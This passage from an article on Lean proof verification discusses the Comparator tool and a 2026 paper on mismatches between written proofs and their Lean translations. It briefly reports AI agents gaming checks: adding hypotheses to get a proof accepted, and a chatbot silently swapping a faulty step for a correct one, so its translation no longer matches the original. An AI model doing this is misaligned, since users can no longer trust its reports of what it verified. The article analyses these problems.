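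A tool called Comparator automates part of this work. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies the intended theorem in a separate file, along with a list of permitted axioms, and the tool can also run a second, independent kernel. If a person has checked the separate file, an agent can't add a hypothesis without being noticed.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three further fixes in September. None of the faults described above depended on such a bug.

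### When the formal proof is a different proof

Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object to treating a successful Lean check as evidence that the written argument is correct.

A chatbot asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean corrected the error instead of reproducing it. The proof claimed that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which is true, but it incorrectly factored p as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot's Lean proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the original proof is invalid. An agent that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result has an incentive to replace a bad step with a good one.

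Their main example is OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean lemma requires m + 5. The paper's argument splits the function into waves with frequencies k = (k₁, k₂), and with m + 4 derivatives each wave contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions these terms have a finite sum, so the written argument appears to work at this point. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that needs one more derivative. In a second example, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the method of proof.

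Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem holds even if the Lean proof differs from the written one. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean version and has to check the written proof by hand.

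Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing one particular paper with its Lean version, as the team did.

A mismatch between a written proof and its formal translation can even help someone tracing assumptions. Another of their examples is the theorem that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof diagonalizes A. The chatbot's Lean translation instead writes the trace as the sum of all the products aᵢⱼ·aⱼᵢ, which are squares because A is symmetric. Diagonalizing can fail over the rational numbers, since the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has eigenvalues ±√2. The Lean proof needs only a number system in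 which squares are never negative. Tracing the assumptions of the written proof would have marked the real numbers as used, but the Lean proof shows that the theorem doesn't need them.
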